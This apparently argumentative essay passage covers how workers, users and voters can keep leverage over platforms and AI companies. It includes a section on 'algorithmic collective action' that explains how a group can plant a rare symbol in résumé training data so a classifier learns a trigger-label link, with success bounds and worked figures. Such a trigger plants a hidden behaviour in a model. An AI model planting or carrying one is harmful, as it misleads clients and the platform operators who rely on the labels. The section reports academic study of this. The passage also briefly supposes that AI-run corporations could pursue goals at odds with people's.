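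The law may give a person a right to an explanation, but using it usually takes help. In April 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to tell drivers more about how their automated systems assigned work and set pay. Each driver held these rights individually, but a drivers' union and a non-profit organisation helped them bring the cases.

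## What groups can do

Groups can learn things that individuals can't, as couriers do when they pool their records. They can also withhold more, and how long this gives them power depends on what they withhold. Work and data stop being useful leverage once machines can supply both, while votes and legal rights remain useful as long as governments respect them.

### Teaching an algorithm a pattern

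A platform's algorithms learn from its users' data, so a group of users can change what the algorithms learn. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that labels freelancers' skills from their résumés. Suppose the members of a group all add the same unusual symbol to their résumés and list themselves as web developers. If the model learns to link the symbol with that label, it will later apply the label to anyone whose résumé contains the symbol.

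Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend this work and give a lower limit on a group's success. For a single group it is:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × (Δ + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)

- S is the share of people who would get the chosen label if they added the symbol.
- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol.
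- Δ is the most by which the chosen label trails the likeliest one among ordinary résumés with the symbol.
- ε is how far the model's estimate of a label's probability may stray from what its data support. It is zero for a perfect learner and must be below 0.5.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 résumés come from the group, and about 100 of the others happen to contain the symbol. If the likeliest label leads the chosen one by 50 percentage points among those 100, they count as a net 50 votes against the chosen label, compared with the group's 500 for it. Those 50 votes could outnumber the group's on some kinds of résumé, but on at most a tenth of résumés overall. A perfect learner would therefore give the chosen label at least 90% of the time. The table shows how this guarantee changes with Δ held at 0.5.

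| Group's share of résumés | Other résumés with the symbol | ε | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 87% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1% | 0 | 75.5% |

Choosing a rarer symbol can help a group more than recruiting four times as many members. Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it reliably controlled the model with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the training data. When it could change only the text, it needed between 1% and 5% of the data to get the model to list the chosen skill, and could not reliably get the model to rank it first.

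The second result is more relevant to most users, because platforms often assign the labels themselves. A platform that notices a strange symbol can also delete it. If people without the skill use the symbol, clients will hire the wrong person and stop trusting the label. Some goals are easier to defend. Hardt and colleagues also show how a group could teach a model to ignore something, such as the length of a video. A platform has less reason to fight a campaign like the one in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), where fans promote a song by reordering their playlists, with only a marginal effect on the quality of everyone's recommendations.

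Before taking any risk, members can pool their data to estimate whether they will succeed. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) finds that these estimates improve with the number of members, so large platforms may be more vulnerable. For example, a group with 0.5% of a platform's 100 million users has half a million members.

Privacy protection can make collective action harder. In differentially private training, a company limits how much any one person's data can change the model and adds random noise. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also weakens groups, since a group's influence is the sum of its members' influence. Users who can't affect training may still be able to change their inputs to the finished model. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) reports that a small coordinated group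 can make a model's results more accurate and fairer this way, without knowing how the model works.

### When several groups act at once

If one group can steer an algorithm, others will try too, and they can interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) simulated pairs of groups that each planted a signal in the same résumé data. In some cases, groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time when acting alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted.

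Battiloro and colleagues' limit explains when this happens. Suppose a second group of 500 wants a different label, and 25 of its résumés (5%) contain the first group's symbol by mistake. This lowers the first group's guarantee from 90% to 85%. If the second group used that symbol in all its résumés, the first would have no guarantee. The overlap would do no harm if both groups wanted the same label. Groups with different aims therefore need to agree on who uses which signal.

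Mistakes by a group's members have a similar effect. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) simulated groups in which some members used the wrong symbol or put it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, these mistakes cut success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members making mistakes did better than one twice as large with 40% making mistakes, so clear instructions may help a group more than recruiting new members.

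All of this requires a platform that keeps learning from its users. If developers train mostly on data from other AI systems, users will have far less to bargain with.

### Withholding data and refusing work

In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data to make a system work less well. *Data Leverage* (2020) explains why small strikes rarely hurt large companies. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10%, and each doubling of its data would cut that rate by a fifth. If a tenth of its users delete their data and the company retrains the system, the rate rises only to 10.3%. A rival with a hundredth as much data would have an error rate of about 44%. If the strikers gave the rival their data, its rate would fall to about 20%.

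Helping a competitor can put more pressure on a company than leaving it, and people can do so without giving up the original service. People who go on a "data strike", by withholding or deleting their data, tend to suffer most from it themselves, since a film recommender without their data will make worse suggestions to them in particular. Deletion also doesn't affect a model the company has already trained, unless the company retrains it or a regulator intervenes. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete facial recognition models as well as the photos used to train them.

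Refusing work has a faster effect. In 2019, two DoorDash drivers started #DeclineNow, a campaign asking drivers to turn down any order paying less than $7. They believed the app would offer each refused order to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. At that rate, an order that starts at $4 reaches $7 after 12 refusals. If the app picks a waiting driver at random each time, 7% of these orders will reach $7 when 80% of drivers take part, and 54% will when 95% take part.

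Drivers outside the campaign also benefit, because they can accept orders that others have pushed up to $5 or $6. In Hardt and colleagues' general model, if joining costs c and outsiders get a fraction γ of the members' benefit, joining is worthwhile only when that benefit exceeds c / (1 − γ). With a cost of 20 and outsiders getting 60%, the benefit must exceed 50. Once a group is large enough to provide that, everyone gains by joining, so organisers mainly need to support the early members. Supporting them is hardest when drivers far outnumber orders, because a driver who refuses an order may wait a long time for the next.

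Drivers also face a legal risk, because competition law may treat self-employed people who agree on a minimum price as a cartel. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain together. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) call for similar protection for journalists, researchers and artists who negotiate with AI companies. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition between separate sellers pushes its price towards zero. Organisations representing many producers could bargain over payment and how companies use the material.

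Meal delivery robots would end the drivers' leverage. Journalists and researchers may keep theirs a little longer, because AI companies want new information as well as the text they have already copied. That leverage would also end if AI systems could do the reporting and research.

### Bargaining over AI at work

A union can use the temporary leverage of a strike to win a contract that limits how companies use AI. In July 2024 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA called a strike against large video game companies, mainly over AI. About a year later, 95% of the members who voted approved an agreement. Companies must now get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of their voice or movements, and must report how they use it. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, to keep companies from breaking the strike by having replicas do their work.

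The agreement runs until 2028, but a clause about AI only helps if it is enforced. A dispute at the news company Politico suggests that such clauses can be. Its journalists' contract required 60 days' notice of important AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken both rules, partly by publishing live AI summaries of political events. The ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared.

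The right to refuse consent protects an actor only while a company wants that actor's voice, so it would do little if a synthetic voice modelled on nobody in particular were good enough. A union that expects this could bargain for something its members would keep after losing their leverage, such as shares. Suppose workers earning $60,000 a year give up a 3% pay rise and receive $1,800 in shares every year instead. With a 5% return, each would own about $22,600 in shares after ten years, which would yield about $1,100 a year. That is useful, but it can't replace a wage, so workers would need to win a much larger stake while employers still need them.

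### Rules that make it easier to leave

Governments can make services easier to leave by requiring interoperability, so that services work with their rivals, and data portability, so that users can take their data elsewhere. Both requirements support the wider spread of technology that Buterin wants, and neither depends on users having labor they can withhold.

The main test so far is the EU's Digital Markets Act, whose duties have applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. It covers companies such as Apple, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, whose main services typically have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must let users continuously transfer their data to other services, offer a choice of browser on phones, and connect their large messaging apps to rival apps that request it.

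The results have been modest. Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after the choice screens appeared, though from a low base. WhatsApp opened to other messaging services in Europe in November 2025, but the first to connect were two small ones, BirdyChat and Haiket. The better-known Signal and Threema had declined because of privacy concerns. The interoperability duty also doesn't cover social networks, so someone who quits Instagram still loses touch with the people on it.

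In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. Apple's fine was about half a day's revenue. Meta later agreed to give users a choice of less personalised advertising, which suggests that the threat of further penalties had some effect. Because of the law, Apple also withheld some features from users in the EU, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac.

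American authorities have used competition law against shared rent software, and it can also protect people's access to AI tools. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. Courts have been more cautious about breaking companies up. In 2025 an American judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

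These rules need a government willing to enforce them. If a state came to rely on a few AI companies for most of its tax revenue, it might hesitate to fine them, even if users still had the legal right to leave.

### AI agents that can pay for the harm they do

Fines and lawsuits also fail if nobody can tell which AI agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that agents can copy themselves, divide up a task and disappear. They propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend itself in court.

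An agent would act for an A-corp by presenting a digital certificate. Other parties could check it against a public registry, which might show that the agent is allowed to spend up to $10,000 until the end of March. Investigators could trace the certificate to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require every AI agent that acts publicly to work through an A-corp.

As in Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI property rights, courts could use fines to deter an A-corp, but only if it had enough to lose. Suppose it could gain $50,000 by fraud, with a 10% chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $500,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If the A-corp owned only $100,000, its expected loss would be $10,000. Requiring a minimum level of assets or insurance would help.

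Arbel and colleagues expect badly governed A-corps to waste their assets and fail, leaving those that pursue consistent goals. The survivors would be easier to deter but also better at achieving their goals, and this selection process wouldn't ensure that those goals are good for people.

One fear is that A-corps would grow rich and speed up gradual disempowerment. One reply is that without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also ban them from critical sectors, or limit their size until they had shown they could be trusted.

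The A-corp registry answers one of Millidge's worries well, because a state must find the wealth that AI systems have diverted before it can recover it. The rest of the reply relies on elections. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting will remain effective once people have lost their economic leverage, and the registry would do little to restore it.

### Playing rivals off against one another

A weak party can gain when stronger ones compete for its support. Suppose one power would pay up to 100 for a country's cooperation and another up to 80. Bidding should raise the payment to just over 80. If the second power loses interest, the first can offer almost nothing. If the first could take what it wanted by force at a cost of 30, it would have no reason to pay more than 30.

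Egypt benefited from such competition during the Cold War, but took considerable risks. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered to help pay for a dam at Aswan, partly to keep the Soviet Union out. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was also buying weapons from the Soviet bloc, and the Americans withdrew their offer in July 1956. Nasser responded by nationalising the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. Both superpowers pressed the invaders to leave, so Egypt kept the canal. In 1958 the Soviet Union agreed to lend money for the dam.

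Laos was in a much worse position. In 1962 the United States, the Soviet Union, China, North Vietnam and other countries promised to respect its neutrality. North Vietnam kept using supply routes through Laos anyway, and the United States dropped more than two million tons of bombs there. Both sides valued the territory, but neither needed the Laotian government's consent to use it.

The same test applies to people dealing with rival AI companies. A town with spare electricity can ask two companies to compete for permission to build a data centre, and win lower bills or a share of the revenue. It has this power only while the companies need its permission, so their rivalry won't help if a national government can overrule the town or the companies can easily build elsewhere.

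### Deciding together

A vote counts even if no one needs the voter's work. But elections show little about what people want on a particular question, and companies can exploit that uncertainty. Taiwan has tried to solve this problem with large online discussions.

In March 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, asking for ideas about false information and scams online. It then selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population, and they met by video in groups of about ten. Most supported requiring platforms to verify who paid for advertisements and making the platforms liable for losses from scams. A law with similar measures passed that July. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the discussions, later reported that scam advertisements had fallen by more than 90%.

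That figure comes from one of the organisers, and it measures the effect of the law, which the government might have proposed anyway. Few people defend scams, so a recommendation that required the government to spend money or give up power would be a harder test, because the participants could not have forced it to act. Even so, moving from discussion to law in a few months is fast, and the process gave politicians evidence that a cross-section of the public would support them against large foreign companies.

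Such discussions would be more useful if governments had to respond publicly to the recommendations by a fixed date, or hold a referendum on those they rejected.

### When the group needs restraining

A group strong enough to resist a company or a state may become another optimiser that its own members can't steer. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that even democratic organisations fall under the control of their leaders, who have more time, skill and information than ordinary members. Officials of a data union, for instance, might accept a poor deal from an AI company because the company also pays the union's running costs.

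The United Auto Workers, a large American union, had a severe form of this problem. Two of its former presidents went to prison for crimes involving members' money. A settlement with the government brought in an outside monitor and gave members a vote on how to choose their leaders. They chose direct elections, and in 2023 a challenger narrowly won the presidency. That year he led a strike that secured pay rises of 25% over about four and a half years. Direct elections had given members more control, but they still needed someone to oversee the president they elected, as in 2025 the monitor reported that he had retaliated against another senior officer.

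Organised opposition within a group can help members hold their leaders to account. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union that had two lasting parties and regularly voted its leaders out. Members could take complaints about the officials in power to the opposing party.

An alliance of several groups also has to decide how to measure success. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) suggests using either the average success rate, weighted by group size, or the rate of the least successful group. If a group of 900 succeeds 95% of the time and a group of 100 succeeds 10% of the time, the average is 86.5%, which hides the smaller group's failure. Judging the alliance by the 10% would give its leaders a reason to help that group.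 The paper also gives each group a way to estimate its own success with only partial knowledge of the others, so a small group would not have to rely on what the leaders report.

The right to leave is another safeguard, but it can destroy a group's leverage. Suppose a data union is close to winning $100 for each member, and the company offers $50 to anyone who quits now. Members who fear that others will accept have a reason to take the money first, and the union may collapse even though everyone would have done better if they had all stayed. Members could instead commit their data for a year at a time, with published accounts and a vote before each renewal. The company would then have to negotiate with a united group, and leaders who had served their members badly would lose the data at the end of the year.
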